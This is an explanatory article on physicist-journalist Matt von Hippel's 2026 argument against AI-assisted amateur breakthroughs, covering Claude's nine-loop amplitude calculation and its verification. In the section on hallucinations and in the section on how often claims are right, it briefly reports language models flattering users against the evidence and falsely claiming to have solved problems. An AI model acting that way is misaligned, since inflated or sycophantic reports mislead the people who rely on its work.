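# Matt von Hippel's argument against amateur physics breakthroughs made with AI (October 2026)

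## The guest post, the readers' letters and the October reply

Matt von Hippel is a science journalist and former theoretical physicist who writes a weekly physics blog, 4 gravitons. On 16 October 2026, in *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong*, he replied to readers who had sent him physics breakthroughs made with the help of AI. He argued that sending him a breakthrough counted against it, because someone with a sound result would usually know of somebody better placed to judge it.

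The readers had found von Hippel through *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), an article he had written three weeks earlier for the science blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. It described a particle physics calculation that Claude had carried out and that von Hippel thought worth publishing, so he had already reported that AI can do serious work in physics. His doubts are about amateurs, meaning people with neither training nor a research post in the field, who work on a big question with a language model and come away convinced they have answered it. A language model is a program such as Claude or ChatGPT that has learned from a vast amount of text, answers in text, and can also write and run code.

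### From amplitudes to journalism

Von Hippel used to study scattering amplitudes, the formulas physicists use to compute how likely particles are to interact in a given way. Physicists can rarely work out these formulas exactly, so they approximate them with a series of corrections called loops. Each additional loop makes the answer more precise but is far harder to compute.

He took his doctorate at Stony Brook University in New York in 2014, spent three years at the Perimeter Institute in Canada and then became an assistant professor in Copenhagen, according to his old profile page at the Niels Bohr International Academy. In a June 2026 post on 4 gravitons, he recalled that his doctoral adviser, leaving for a sabbatical, sent him to work with Lance Dixon, a leading figure in the field, and that he and Dixon went on to write many papers together. One of these, written with several colleagues,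 was *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory at Six and Seven Loops* (2019). Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The theory in the title, which physicists use as a testing ground, is related to the real theory of that force but simpler. Claude's calculation in 2026 took the same amplitude to nine loops, so von Hippel was writing about a problem he had once worked on.

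For years, von Hippel moved from one temporary contract to the next while applying for permanent jobs all over the world (*Enfin, Permanent*, 2023). In September 2023 he started as a permanent researcher at the Institute for Theoretical Physics of CEA Paris-Saclay, a French government laboratory, but he gave up the job within months. Over the next year he looked for work in industry, taught himself new programming tools while working on one more amplitudes project, and sold his first reported pieces, three to *Quanta Magazine* and one to *Ars Technica*. *Quanta* now lists him as a contributing writer, and he has also written for *Scientific American* and *Physics Today*. He also advises companies on science communication, according to *Who Am I?*, his blog's author page.

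Von Hippel trained as a researcher rather than a reporter. In a 4 gravitons post on how academics and journalists earn their living, he wrote that he got into journalism by impressing editors with his prose, not with any gift for finding out the truth. Readers claiming a breakthrough could thus approach him as a physicist who might go through their equations or as a journalist who might publicize their work. In the October post, he declines to do either.

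### The challenge and the guest post

At a conference in June 2026 in honour of Dixon's birthday, one of the speakers, Anastasia Volovich, proposed the nine-loop calculation as a benchmark for claims that AI is taking over the field. On 7 August von Hippel turned this into a public challenge to AI companies in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026). The title is a joke about a pattern he had noticed, in which scholars doubt that AI can do their work until it reaches their own subject. He admitted that he might be the next to fit the pattern, but issued the challenge anyway.

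He judged AI's results on amplitudes up to then to be at the level of a student's work. He wanted to see AI solve one of the field's big outstanding problems, such as the nine-loop amplitude or the question of whether N=8 supergravity, a theory of gravity with an unusual amount of symmetry, starts to give infinite answers at seven loops. The AI also had to manage with the computing power that an ordinary academic can get. Researchers already had methods that would in principle solve all of these problems, he argued, but lacked enough computers to carry them out. An AI that succeeded with an academic's computing power would have overcome a limit that everybody in the field took seriously.

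At the end of August, two physicists at Anthropic told von Hippel that Claude had completed the nine-loop calculation, according to Zhang Mengran (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The company then invited him to write about the result. His guest post appeared on 25 September, on a blog Anthropic had launched in March for articles about AI and science by its staff and outsiders. He opened by explaining why he had wanted such a test. He is not an AI expert, and the well-informed people he listens to disagree. Some expect superintelligence within a few years, while others are convinced that language models are close to their limit. Before taking a side, he wanted to see a language model make progress on something he knew was hard because he had tried something similar.

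On the same day he published a question-and-answer companion piece, *It Got to My Field* (2026), on his own blog. The first question was whether readers could trust an article that Anthropic had paid for. Von Hippel said he had asked for the money himself, since freelance writers have no salary, and that the rate was about the middle of what he earns from journalism. Anthropic could only suggest light edits. He had signed nothing, not even a non-disclosure agreement, so that he could tell readers if the company pressured him. Anthropic asked him to clarify a few points and add detail on the science, and he did not change his conclusions.

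He also acknowledged that he had not seen the logs of Claude's work and had not started out sceptical. He saw little reason for suspicion, mainly because nothing Anthropic described struck him as outlandish, and it largely matched what he expected of Claude Science, the company's platform for researchers. He added that Anthropic had used a publicly available model, so physicists would soon be trying it on similar problems and would catch any exaggeration. The model's availability also helps to explain the letters, because a reader who finished the guest post on 25 September could pay to put their own question to the model that had produced the result.

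Some of what von Hippel wrote that day could be read as encouragement. He advised that if you cannot solve a problem but think someone from another field or with better programming skills could, AI can probably solve it. But he also set limits that are easy to miss. The nine-loop problem came with a clear recipe, which physicists had refined over several papers, and he stressed that following it for around $1,000 showed little about whether AI can make "field-defining breakthroughs". He had also seen people online talk of AI solving quantum gravity, the problem of fitting gravity together with quantum mechanics. He thought the difficulty there was a choice between unwelcome options rather than a lack of skill, because every known approach requires physicists to accept something they would rather not. The people who wrote to him afterwards believed they had outdone the nine-loop calculation,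 but his account of that calculation gave this belief the least support.

### How a physics result becomes public

Von Hippel described the nine-loop calculation as publishable and said that journals and "arXiv moderators" had not accepted his correspondents' work. In both remarks, he assumes readers know something about how physicists publish.

Physicists usually put a paper online before any journal has agreed to print it. A paper at this stage is called a preprint, and the main place for preprints in physics and mathematics is arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free public server. Journals still matter for careers and prestige, but even *Physical Review Letters*, which von Hippel considers arguably the most prestigious journal in physics, takes far longer than arXiv to publish a paper. In a post about that journal, he noted that physicists do their actual reading on arXiv. Volunteer moderators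 look over each arXiv submission and can reject it, but they do not check it line by line. A journal's referees do that closer reading. The editor chooses them from specialists who currently publish on the question or method at issue and so can judge a new result on it.

A result can be publishable without being a breakthrough. It has to be new, include enough of its method for others to check, hold up when referees look for mistakes, and matter to at least a few people who work on the subject. Much of the physics that meets this standard consists of what physicists call bounds. For instance, a team might show that dark matter cannot consist of particles with a certain mass and charge, so the next experiment has to look elsewhere. Von Hippel, who has written about bounds on his blog, points out that most work in physics is of this kind and that it rarely makes the news.

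Papers also let physicists look up results and see how they were obtained. Anyone who looks up the mass of the electron on the website of the Particle Data Group, which collects such measurements, can follow a link to the paper behind the number, where the experimenters explain their reasoning and procedure. If neither arXiv nor a journal will take an amateur's paper, the amateur loses respectability, and other physicists have no ordinary way to find the claim and test it.

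### What von Hippel told his readers

Von Hippel addressed the October post to people who had found him through Anthropic's site. Some of them, he wrote, wanted to share something they had achieved with AI that was even more impressive than the nine-loop calculation and that the journals and arXiv would not acknowledge. He guessed that they might want him to check the mathematics or write about the result, or might simply think it was neat. He replied that he was usually the wrong person to ask. Even as a working physicist he could have judged only a short list of ideas, and he no longer follows his old subject closely enough to verify anything in it. As a journalist, he has to find an independent expert who will speak well of a result before his editors will run the story. Whatever the senders wanted, he argued, they needed a specialist first. Those who did not know which specialist to approach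 had probably not read the papers in the field, which made it more likely that they had talked themselves into something nonsensical. He closed by advising readers, from his own working experience, to use AI on a subject whose technical literature they enjoy reading.

Von Hippel does not say how many letters he received, and he does not work through the mistakes in any of them. The post is therefore poor evidence about the letters, because readers can't tell what share of them were wrong or whether any were right. It has to stand as an argument about what a sender's choice of recipient reveals. His description complicates that argument. If the journals and arXiv had already rejected a result, there was reason to doubt it before it reached him, and the sender's choice to write to him is only part of the case against it.

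He had given professional scientists similar advice earlier in 2026, in a guide for those who wonder whether their work is newsworthy. He explained that journalists rely on experts to judge an idea's merit, and he told anyone struggling to convince people that a result mattered to start with colleagues rather than with him.

Near the end of the October post, von Hippel addressed readers who believe that their own way of working with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, makes them "immune to AI hallucinations". A hallucination is a false statement, source or calculation that a language model presents as true. Anthropic warned in *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026), the first post on the blog where von Hippel's guest post later appeared, that models can hallucinate results and can be "overly sycophantic". Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user or praise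 them against the evidence. Someone working alone may therefore get a wrong calculation and praise for it from the same program. Von Hippel did not trace any reader's result to either fault. His argument starts from whom the sender chose to write to, and he can apply it without reading the mathematics.

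## The nine-loop calculation and how it was checked

The nine-loop result came from a language model, as the readers' breakthroughs did, but physicists have much better reason to believe it. Claude used a method that had already worked at lower loops and reached the same answer in two ways. Anthropic then took the answer to Lance Dixon, who held the previous record and knew how to test a new result.

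### Six gluons and nine loops

In a six-particle amplitude, two particles collide and four come out, or three collide and three come out, as von Hippel explained in *Hexagon Functions IV Steinmann Harder* (2016), a 4 gravitons post about his own work on the problem. The particles here are gluons. Six is the smallest number that leaves physicists much to work out in this theory, because its symmetries settle the amplitudes for four and five. The six-gluon amplitude depends on three ratios of the particles' momenta (Dixon and Liu, *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, 2023).

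Physicists traditionally compute amplitudes with Feynman diagrams, drawings of the ways particles could interact. The simplest diagrams have no closed loops and give a first approximation. In a diagram with loops, extra particles appear and vanish, and physicists have to add up the contributions from every momentum those particles could have, so each loop adds another integral. In *Planar N = 4 at High Loops and Large Multiplicity*, a talk on joint work with Dixon, von Hippel and others, McLeod (2020) identified these integrals as the usual bottleneck, even in simple theories. Most calculations stop at two or three loops. The most precise prediction in particle physics goes only to five, according to the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan's detailed report on Claude's calculation, *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026).

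Physicists can carry calculations further in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory. The modern theory of the strong force is a Yang-Mills theory, a type that Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954. The N=4 version adds particles and symmetries that nobody has seen in nature, and these make many complicated terms cancel. "Planar" means that physicists keep only the diagrams they can draw on a page without crossing lines.

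The simplified theory still has some bearing on real particles. Dixon and Li (2026), in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, give the example of a Higgs boson interacting with gluons. The most complicated part of the realistic answer matches the N=4 answer through two loops, and also at three loops in the planar approximation. They caution that the connection is not always this precise.

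High loop orders also let physicists study how the series of corrections behaves. In most particle theories, adding more loops eventually stops bringing the series closer to the right answer. Physicists expect the planar N=4 series to converge if the force is weak enough, with each coefficient eventually about −16 times the one before. Dixon and Li show that for the six-gluon amplitude, this ratio had still not settled everywhere at eight loops, so a ninth loop adds one more value to compare.

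Von Hippel expected the ninth loop to need too much computing power because the work in such calculations typically grows exponentially with the number of loops, or faster. He deliberately chose a problem with this kind of difficulty. He wrote in the guest post that progress in mathematics comes from ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it, while the difficulty of a computation "felt more solid" to him. In his August challenge on 4 gravitons, he also connected the problem to arguments about dangerous AI. When people imagine an AI designing self-replicating nanobots, critics reply that it would need more computing power than anyone can build. An AI that got around a computing limit in amplitudes would make this reply less convincing.

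### Guessing the form and fixing the numbers

Dixon and his collaborators avoid the integrals with a method called the bootstrap. They write down the most general formula the answer could have, with unknown coefficients, and then use everything else they know about the answer to find them.

A made-up example with three unknowns shows how this works. Suppose physicists want a quantity *F* that depends on two variables, *x* and *y*, and they have good reason to think that it has the form

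*F* = *Ax*² + *Bxy* + *Cy*²

They don't know *A*, *B* or *C*. Suppose *x* and *y* belong to two identical particles. Swapping them can't change the answer, so *A* and *C* must be equal. An easier calculation for the case *y* = 0 gives *F* = 3*x*², so *A* and *C* are both 3. They also know that *F* must be zero when *x* and *y* are equal, so 3 + *B* + 3 = 0 and *B* is −6. This gives them the formula *F* = 3*x*² − 6*xy* + 3*y*² without doing any integrals.

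They can also test the formula. If someone has separately worked out that *F* is 12 when *x* is 3 and *y* is 1, the formula should give 12 for those values. The 12 wasn't used to find the coefficients, so an earlier mistake would probably make the formula give a different number. If the guess about the general form was wrong, they often find out even earlier, because no choice of coefficients satisfies all the conditions.

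The real formulas use polylogarithms, a family of functions that extends the ordinary logarithm. Physicists keep track of them with a shorthand called the symbol, in which each term is a string of letters, or "word", with a number in front. Each letter stands for a simple combination of the momenta. Each word has two letters per loop, so the words in a nine-loop amplitude have 18 letters.

Dixon and Li give the symbol for a form factor, which is closely related to an amplitude but has an outside source, such as a Higgs boson, that produces the particles. Their form factor involves three gluons, and its symbol needs only six letters, *a* to *f*. At one loop, the symbol is −2 times the word *bd*, plus the versions of this word produced by swapping the gluons. At two loops, it has only two basic words, *bddd* with the coefficient 8 and *bbbd* with 16.

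Physical principles rule out most other words. For instance, every word must start with *a*, *b* or *c*, and *a* can never stand next to *d*. Six letters make almost 1.7 million eight-letter words, but the rules leave only 1,251 independent combinations of them.

For a second form factor at eight loops, Dixon and Li built 16-letter words by joining possible front halves to possible back halves. They had 1,495 front halves, including some terms that the symbol leaves out, and 403 back halves, so they began with 602,485 unknown coefficients. After applying the other conditions, they fixed the remaining coefficients using a separate prediction for what happens when two of the gluons move in almost the same direction. This step corresponds to setting *y* to zero in the example.

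### The record before Claude

Zhang recounts that Dixon's group extended the six-gluon amplitude from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Von Hippel co-authored the five-loop calculation in 2016. The group applied the bootstrap directly to the amplitude up to seven loops, then reached eight by using an unexpected connection with the three-gluon form factor.

In *Folding Amplitudes into Form Factors*, Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues (2021) noticed that they could turn the form factor's symbol into the symbol of the six-gluon amplitude by replacing its letters according to a fixed rule and reversing every word. They called this antipodal duality and found evidence for it through seven loops, the most for which anyone then knew the amplitude. The form factor is easier to compute than the amplitude, and physicists computed it through eight loops in *Bootstrapping a Stress-Tensor Form Factor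 through Eight Loops* (2022).

Dixon and Liu then used the duality to turn that result into an amplitude. Reversing the words took considerable work, since the symbol had over 1.67 billion terms when written out in full. The form factor depends on two variables and the amplitude on three, so the duality fixes the amplitude only on a surface inside a three-dimensional space. When they extended it to the rest of the space, they found nine independent functions that vanish on the surface, so the duality couldn't determine their coefficients. Symmetry reduced the nine unknown coefficients to three, which they fixed using the amplitude's known behaviour at one special point.

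Dixon and Liu then compared the finished amplitude with predictions for several extreme arrangements of the particles, and it agreed with all of them. They hadn't needed most of these predictions to construct the amplitude. The same kinds of test matter for the nine-loop result too, because physicists can use them to check an answer regardless of who or what produced it.

### What Claude did

After 2023, Dixon's group worked on the nine-loop calculation but did not finish it. According to Xinzhiyuan, Dixon compared the work to building a house of cards, because one wrong sign or one bug in the code can ruin the whole calculation.

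Anthropic's physicists asked a model called Claude Fable 5.1, running on Claude Science, for the six-particle amplitude in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops. Xinzhiyuan reports that they didn't walk Claude through the method. One of them wrote that they were going to bed and would be away for some hours. They told Claude to keep working unless they stopped it, and to report its progress every four to six hours. It ran for several days.

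On the direct route, Claude used the original form of the bootstrap. It set up a general formula for the six-gluon amplitude, then applied physical conditions to eliminate candidates. It worked in Python with SymPy, a free algebra library.

The other route went through the form factor, as Dixon and Liu's had. At nine loops, the established approach would have led to 1.85 million unknowns, and the equations for them didn't fit in the computer's memory. Claude used antipodal duality to guess part of the answer in advance. Together with symmetry, this cut the unknowns to 76,000, and the physical conditions then left only one solution.

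Claude worked in whole numbers throughout the form-factor route, so no rounding errors could build up. It could also repeat the calculation with different large prime numbers, each time keeping only the remainders after dividing by the prime so that the numbers didn't grow too long. If the results for different primes didn't fit together, there was an error.

The answer, translated back into an amplitude, had more than 30 billion terms on a single surface, about 18 times as many as at eight loops. Physicists normally store such results in a nested form, defining each function through simpler ones, which keeps the number of coefficients far smaller. When Anthropic's team compared the results of the two routes, more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients agreed, according to Zhang.

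A bug in one of the programs would almost certainly have spoiled this agreement. The match is also some evidence that antipodal duality holds at nine loops, because the direct route doesn't rely on it. Dixon and Li admit that the duality "is not well understood", and without the direct route, its failure at nine loops could have gone unnoticed until someone tested the result. But Claude wrote the code for both routes, so if it had misread the problem, or a condition in one of the published papers, it could have made the same mistake in both.

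### Three prices for one result

Accounts of the calculation put its cost at about $100, about $1,000 or several thousand dollars. The figures are compatible because they cover different things.

The lowest figure is for running the Python code on the direct route, which Xinzhiyuan equates to renting 96 processors for a week. It excludes Claude's usage. With that included, at the prices an ordinary customer pays, each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000, and the two together cost a few thousand dollars.

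Von Hippel's figure of "$1,000 or so", in his companion post on 4 gravitons, is close to the price of one route. He added that the language model accounted for at least 90% of the computing cost, which is consistent with $100 for the calculation itself. He found this a little crazy, since a person who wrote the code would have needed about a tenth of the computing power. But he had applied for grants that set aside more than $1,000 a year for travel, and he thought a physics result was a better use of the money than airfare. He also compared the $1,000 with the $15 million he said OpenAI had paid to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

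All of these are computing costs. They don't include the time of Anthropic's physicists, who recognized that the problem was worth trying, or the time Dixon spent on the answer afterwards. An amateur who pays for the same model doesn't get this help from physicists.

### Dixon's check and a second nine-loop result

Dixon heard about the result on 1 September and took two weeks to verify it, Xinzhiyuan reports. He was unusually well prepared because his group had been training small networks, similar to language models, to predict amplitudes at higher loops, knowing it had the tools to check any candidate a machine produced. Claude had also given its answer in the format his group uses. Dixon concluded that the result was correct and remarked that while he was checking it, Claude was also checking all of his group's earlier work.

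His judgement carries weight because few people know the calculation better, but he has a stake in the result. He is von Hippel's former co-author, and Claude's success confirmed methods that he and his collaborators had spent years developing. On the other hand, Anthropic had just beaten his group to the next loop, and a mistake in Claude's answer would have left the problem open for them. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist who works with him, wrote on X that he was still digesting the news and wished they had had the time and resources to do it themselves.

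Neither Zhang nor Xinzhiyuan mentions any payment or other financial tie between Anthropic and Dixon, and von Hippel's account suggests that the company hadn't involved Dixon in the work. Anthropic approached him only after Claude had finished. This surprised von Hippel, who had expected the company to talk to an academic before it started, as AI companies had mostly done until then. He has since told Anthropic to contact one of the scientists involved before it tries any other problem on his list.

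Other physicists can download Anthropic's files from Zenodo, a public repository for research data, and run their own tests rather than rely on Dixon's word. Zhang notes that the details of the method still need further independent scrutiny.

They can also look at another group's work. On 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, Song He of the Institute of Theoretical Physics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues posted their own data for the six-gluon amplitude on Zenodo, covering two to nine loops. The data contain only the core of the answer, which von Hippel describes as most of the result.

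Song He's group also used AI, but much less. OpenAI's GPT-6 worked out some of the conditions on the coefficients, while the physicists designed the overall calculation. Dixon joked that he had been scooped first by a machine and then by humans and a machine together.

The second result makes the nine-loop answer easier to trust because physicists can compare files from two groups that used different AI systems. It also makes Claude's achievement look less exceptional, since by September 2026 specialists could get most of the way to nine loops with modest help from AI.

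### How much of this was Claude's own work

Dixon's check settles whether the answer is right, but the evidence that Claude had little help is weaker. The coefficients would be the same even if a physicist had intervened regularly. The account of a short prompt and an unattended run comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Von Hippel, whom the company paid for his article, hadn't seen the logs.

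Anthropic's physicists must have run Fable 5.1 before the public could use it, because they told von Hippel at the end of August that the calculation was done, and Xinzhiyuan gives the model's release date as 1 September. This qualifies one of his reasons for trusting the company, which was that it had used a publicly available model. Other physicists could still test the company's account, because the model was available by the time his article appeared.

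The calculation was also a different test from the one von Hippel had intended. He had thought that only a new technique could make nine loops feasible for an academic, but wrote afterwards that the problem "didn't need that". If a week on 96 processors was enough, he had overestimated the computing power required. The difficulty of writing long, fragile code without a mistake was at least part of what had held people back, and Claude wrote that code. Claude came closer to meeting the original challenge on the form-factor route, where it got around a real memory limit, although it used a duality that Dixon and his co-authors had discovered five years earlier.

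Claude could take almost everything else it needed from the literature too. Dixon wrote that, apart from himself and his co-authors, Claude might understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone in the world. He called it a great success that language models can carry out complicated recipes physicists have devised, and said the time to be truly shaken would be when they propose new physical principles before humans do. Many of von Hippel's correspondents believed that they and their chatbots had already done something like that, in areas where they had no recipe to follow and no expert like Dixon to check the answer.

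## Why sending a result to the wrong person counts against it

Dixon could test the nine-loop amplitude because he had spent years on the problem. The readers who wrote to von Hippel needed someone who knew their own problems equally well. In his October post on 4 gravitons, he argues that they would have known whom to ask if they had understood what they were claiming. The argument has six steps:

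1. Scientists are narrow specialists. They work with particular methods or towards particular goals, so even "theoretical particle physics" is too broad a label for what one of them knows.
2. A good idea therefore has a short list of people who can judge it. They are either trying to do the same thing or using the same methods for something else.
3. These people write the papers on the subject, so anyone who reads the papers knows who they are.
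4. Von Hippel has left research and no longer belongs on any such list.
5. Someone who sends him a result has therefore probably not read the papers.
6. Someone who has not read the papers cannot tell a sound result from nonsense.

If all this is right, the letter counts against the result. Most of the steps hold usually but not always, and von Hippel qualifies them. He says he is the wrong person "most of the time" and calls a sender's failure to realize this "a bad sign".

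### What a letter can establish

Evidence against a result makes it less likely to be right, whether the chance falls from 90% to 80% or from 1% to 0.1%. Saying that the result is *probably* wrong is a stronger claim, because the chance has to end up below half, and that depends on where it started. Somebody has to find the mistake before anyone can say that the result *is* wrong.

In his title, von Hippel claims only that the letter is evidence against the result, and his premises support this as long as they are usually true. They don't show that the result is probably wrong, because he never estimates how many amateur breakthroughs are right to begin with. He may well have a low figure in mind, and many physicists would agree with him, but his argument doesn't establish it. He doesn't say that any particular result is wrong, which he couldn't know without reading it.

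Von Hippel also concludes that he "shouldn't trust" the sender or the sender's "AI methods about the result". This is easier to defend, because if the only reason to believe a calculation is the assurance of a stranger who can't judge it, that assurance is worth very little. The calculation may still be right, but von Hippel would need some other reason to think so.

### The inference in numbers

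Two quantities determine how much the letter should change anyone's mind. The prior probability is how likely the claim was before the letter arrived. The likelihood ratio is how much more often people send such letters when their claims are true than when they are false. Nobody has measured either for letters to physics bloggers, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose people claim 10,000 breakthroughs and 1 in 100 is right, which makes 100 right claims and 9,900 wrong ones. Suppose 10% of the people with right claims write to a non-specialist, while 60% of the people with wrong claims do. The non-specialists then receive 10 right results and 5,940 wrong ones, so 1 letter in 595 contains a right result.

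Odds give the same answer faster. Before the letter, the odds that a claim is right are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 60%, or one sixth. Multiplying the odds by one sixth gives 1 to 594, which is 1 chance in 595. Changing the invented figures changes the answer a great deal:

| Chance of being right before the letter | Right claimants who write to a non-specialist | Wrong claimants who do | Chance of being right after the letter |
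|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 60% | 1 in 595 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 60% | about 1 in 120 |
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 60% | 1 in 7 |

If half of the people with right claims also write to non-specialists, von Hippel learns almost nothing about whether a claim is right from the fact that it was sent to him, because people with right claims and people with wrong ones behave so similarly.

With a prior of 1 in 100, the result already had a 99% chance of being wrong before the letter arrived, and the letter raises this to 99.8% at most. A busy person could reasonably leave the paper unread in either case. The letter makes a practical difference when the claim starts with an even chance of being right, because someone who would have read the paper at 1 in 2 might sensibly put it aside at 1 in 7.

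The same invented figures, a prior of 1 in 100 and rates of 10% and 60%, also apply to the results that specialists receive. If everyone who doesn't write to a non-specialist writes to a specialist, then out of every 10,000 results, specialists get 90 right ones and 3,960 wrong ones, so 1 in 45 is right. A result sent to a specialist is therefore more than twice as likely to be right as the prior, but it is still very probably wrong.

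If a journal or arXiv has already rejected a result, a letter to a blogger should count for less against it, because the rejection and the letter may have the same cause. Someone who doesn't know the field is likely to write a paper that moderators reject and then send it to the wrong person. Someone whose correct paper was rejected by arXiv also has more reason to try a blogger than someone whose paper is already online. So among rejected results, right and wrong claimants probably differ less in how likely they are to write to a blogger than they do among results in general.

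### How often such claims are right

The prior probability is hard to estimate because people publicize AI's successes far more than its failures. The mathematician Terence Tao made this complaint about AI and open mathematical problems in a 2026 lecture. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom responded by testing five AI systems and reporting every failure. They gave each system the same 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each system could spend $300 per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

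This is the share of problems that the models solved, but von Hippel's argument depends on the share of their claimed solutions that are right. Suppose a model solves 3 problems in 100. If it reports that it couldn't solve the other 97, all its claimed solutions are right. If it wrongly claims to have solved 30 of them, only 1 claimed solution in 11 is right, and an amateur who can't tell which ones are right may believe them all.

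Models do much better on questions that physicists already know how to answer. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test that Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, ran with a colleague. The two asked other physicists for unpublished results, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day to work out. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the problems.

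If an amateur's claim started with a 90% chance of being right, a letter to the wrong person would reduce this to 60%, using the same 10% and 60% rates, so the result would still probably be right. But Raju's contributors were specialists who chose problems they knew had answers. Von Hippel's correspondents believed they had outdone the nine-loop calculation, so the much worse results on unsolved problems are a better guide to their chances.

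### Where the steps can fail

The step from "you wrote to me" to "you have not read the papers" is the easiest to attack. Specialists may ignore strangers, so someone with a correct result could write to all the right people, hear nothing and then try a blogger. An outsider described a similar experience in a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2008 blog post *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*. The commenter said that nobody had read or cited their five papers in good physics journals, and that almost no academics answered letters from strangers. If enough people with correct results are in this position, the invented 10% could easily be 50%, and the letter would count little against the result.

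Aaronson's reply to the commenter suggests an answer. He said he spent a lot of time on unsolicited email, and he advised outsiders to mention something specific in the recipient's work that explained why they were writing to that person rather than someone else. Somebody who knows the field can do that, and can also tell a blogger which specialists they have already tried. A letter with this information should count much less against the result than one from a sender who seems not to know that any specialists exist. Von Hippel's harshest remarks are about people who "don't know who to contact", but he assumes too quickly that this describes most of the people who contact him.

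Anyone who had used AI on physics might also have written to von Hippel simply because of his guest post, however many papers they had read. Von Hippel points out that the post named several physicists who still work on amplitudes, so its readers already had better people to write to. This is a good answer if the result is about amplitudes, but it is less help to someone with a theory of dark matter.

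Von Hippel is closer to the field than most journalists, and he could probably still spot a bad mistake in a paper about amplitudes. But confirming a good result would be harder, because he would have to know what others have done since he left. He misjudged the computing power needed for nine loops, which supports his point.

A more basic objection is that a proof can be correct whatever the faults of the person who sends it. In the spring of 2026, a 23-year-old with no mathematical training gave ChatGPT one of Erdős's old problems, and the model produced a proof in 80 minutes. Tao confirmed the result, according to Hi-News.ru's *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026). If von Hippel's last premise is true, this person couldn't have told the proof from nonsense, but it was still correct.

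Von Hippel can accept this. The sender's background matters when someone with little else to go on has to decide whether to read a proof, but not once a mathematician like Tao has confirmed it. The proof also reached a specialist, which helps von Hippel's case. BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* recounts that Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had been working on the problem for seven years when he received the answer in an unexpected email.

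When a result falls between fields, it may be unclear who the specialists are. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes building BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, and Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Someone with such a result could know one field's papers thoroughly and not know whom to ask in the other.

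But this meant Schwartz needed more help from specialists. Many of the connections Claude found were technically correct but didn't particularly interest scientists until he worked with people in each field to find questions they cared about. A claimed breakthrough can also fail to interest scientists, even if all its mathematics is right. Von Hippel also allows for work between fields, since his list of possible judges includes people who use the same methods for other purposes.

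The premise that only a few people can judge a good idea is weaker for results that a computer can check. If an amateur sends a proof in Lean and the program accepts it, the recipient can be confident that the steps are valid, whoever the sender is. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the sender's claim and is worth proving. Lean also only helps if the result is a mathematical statement that can be written in it. A proposal about what dark matter is made of also has to agree with observations, which a proof checker can't test.

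### David Smith and the hat

Von Hippel's argument is about how people choose whom to write to, so an amateur who had a real breakthrough is a useful example. In November 2022 David Smith, a retired print technician in Bridlington, Yorkshire, was experimenting with shapes on his computer when he found a 13-sided tile that looked a little like a hat. His tiles usually settled into a repeating pattern or soon stopped fitting together. The hat did neither, so he cut 60 copies out of card and continued by hand, according to Quanta Magazine's *Hobbyist Finds Math’s Elusive ‘Einstein’ Tile* (2023).

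Mathematicians had been looking for a tile like this for about fifty years. They wanted a single shape whose copies could cover an infinite flat surface without gaps or overlaps, but never in a repeating pattern. Roger Penrose had done it with two shapes in the 1970s, but nobody had since found one simple shape that worked alone.

Smith shared the hat with Craig Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada. According to the university, the two had been in touch over the years and belonged to the same mailing list for people interested in tiling. Smith also knew that Kaplan had recently published a paper on a related question, how many complete rings of copies can fit around a tile, and had written software for it. On 17 November Smith wrote to ask whether the software could build large patches of hats.

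Kaplan recalled in an interview with Tim Chartier that he stalled at first because he wanted to finish teaching for the term. Smith kept sending pictures of his paper patches until Kaplan was hooked. A week after his first message, Smith suggested that the hat might be the tile everyone was looking for.

Kaplan's program gave them good reason to think so. Nobody had found a tile that filled more than six rings, apart from tiles that can make repeating patterns. The hat filled 16 before Kaplan stopped the program. This wasn't a proof, and in January 2023 they brought in the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss and Joseph Myers, a software engineer with a doctorate in combinatorics. Myers proved the result eight days after they contacted him.

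Smith had no research post, but he knew who worked on his problem and wrote to one of them, Kaplan, for a specific reason, as von Hippel expects someone with a good idea to do. He first asked Kaplan to run a program, not to judge a breakthrough, and made his larger claim only after showing him more of the evidence. But Kaplan already knew Smith and still put him off. A stranger with the same tile might have got no answer and tried somebody less suitable.

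Other amateurs with correct results have written to non-specialists. *Quanta* mentions Marjorie Rice, a Californian housewife who found a new family of pentagon tilings in 1975. She sent her work to Martin Gardner, who wrote the mathematical games column in *Scientific American* but was not a research mathematician. Gardner passed it on to Doris Schattschneider, a mathematician who could judge it. If he had ignored amateurs' letters because they belonged with a specialist, he would have missed a real discovery. However, Gardner was a natural person for Rice to contact because he had recently written about pentagon tilings. Von Hippel is a similarly natural contact for readers with results about amplitudes, but not for those who think they have solved quantum gravity.

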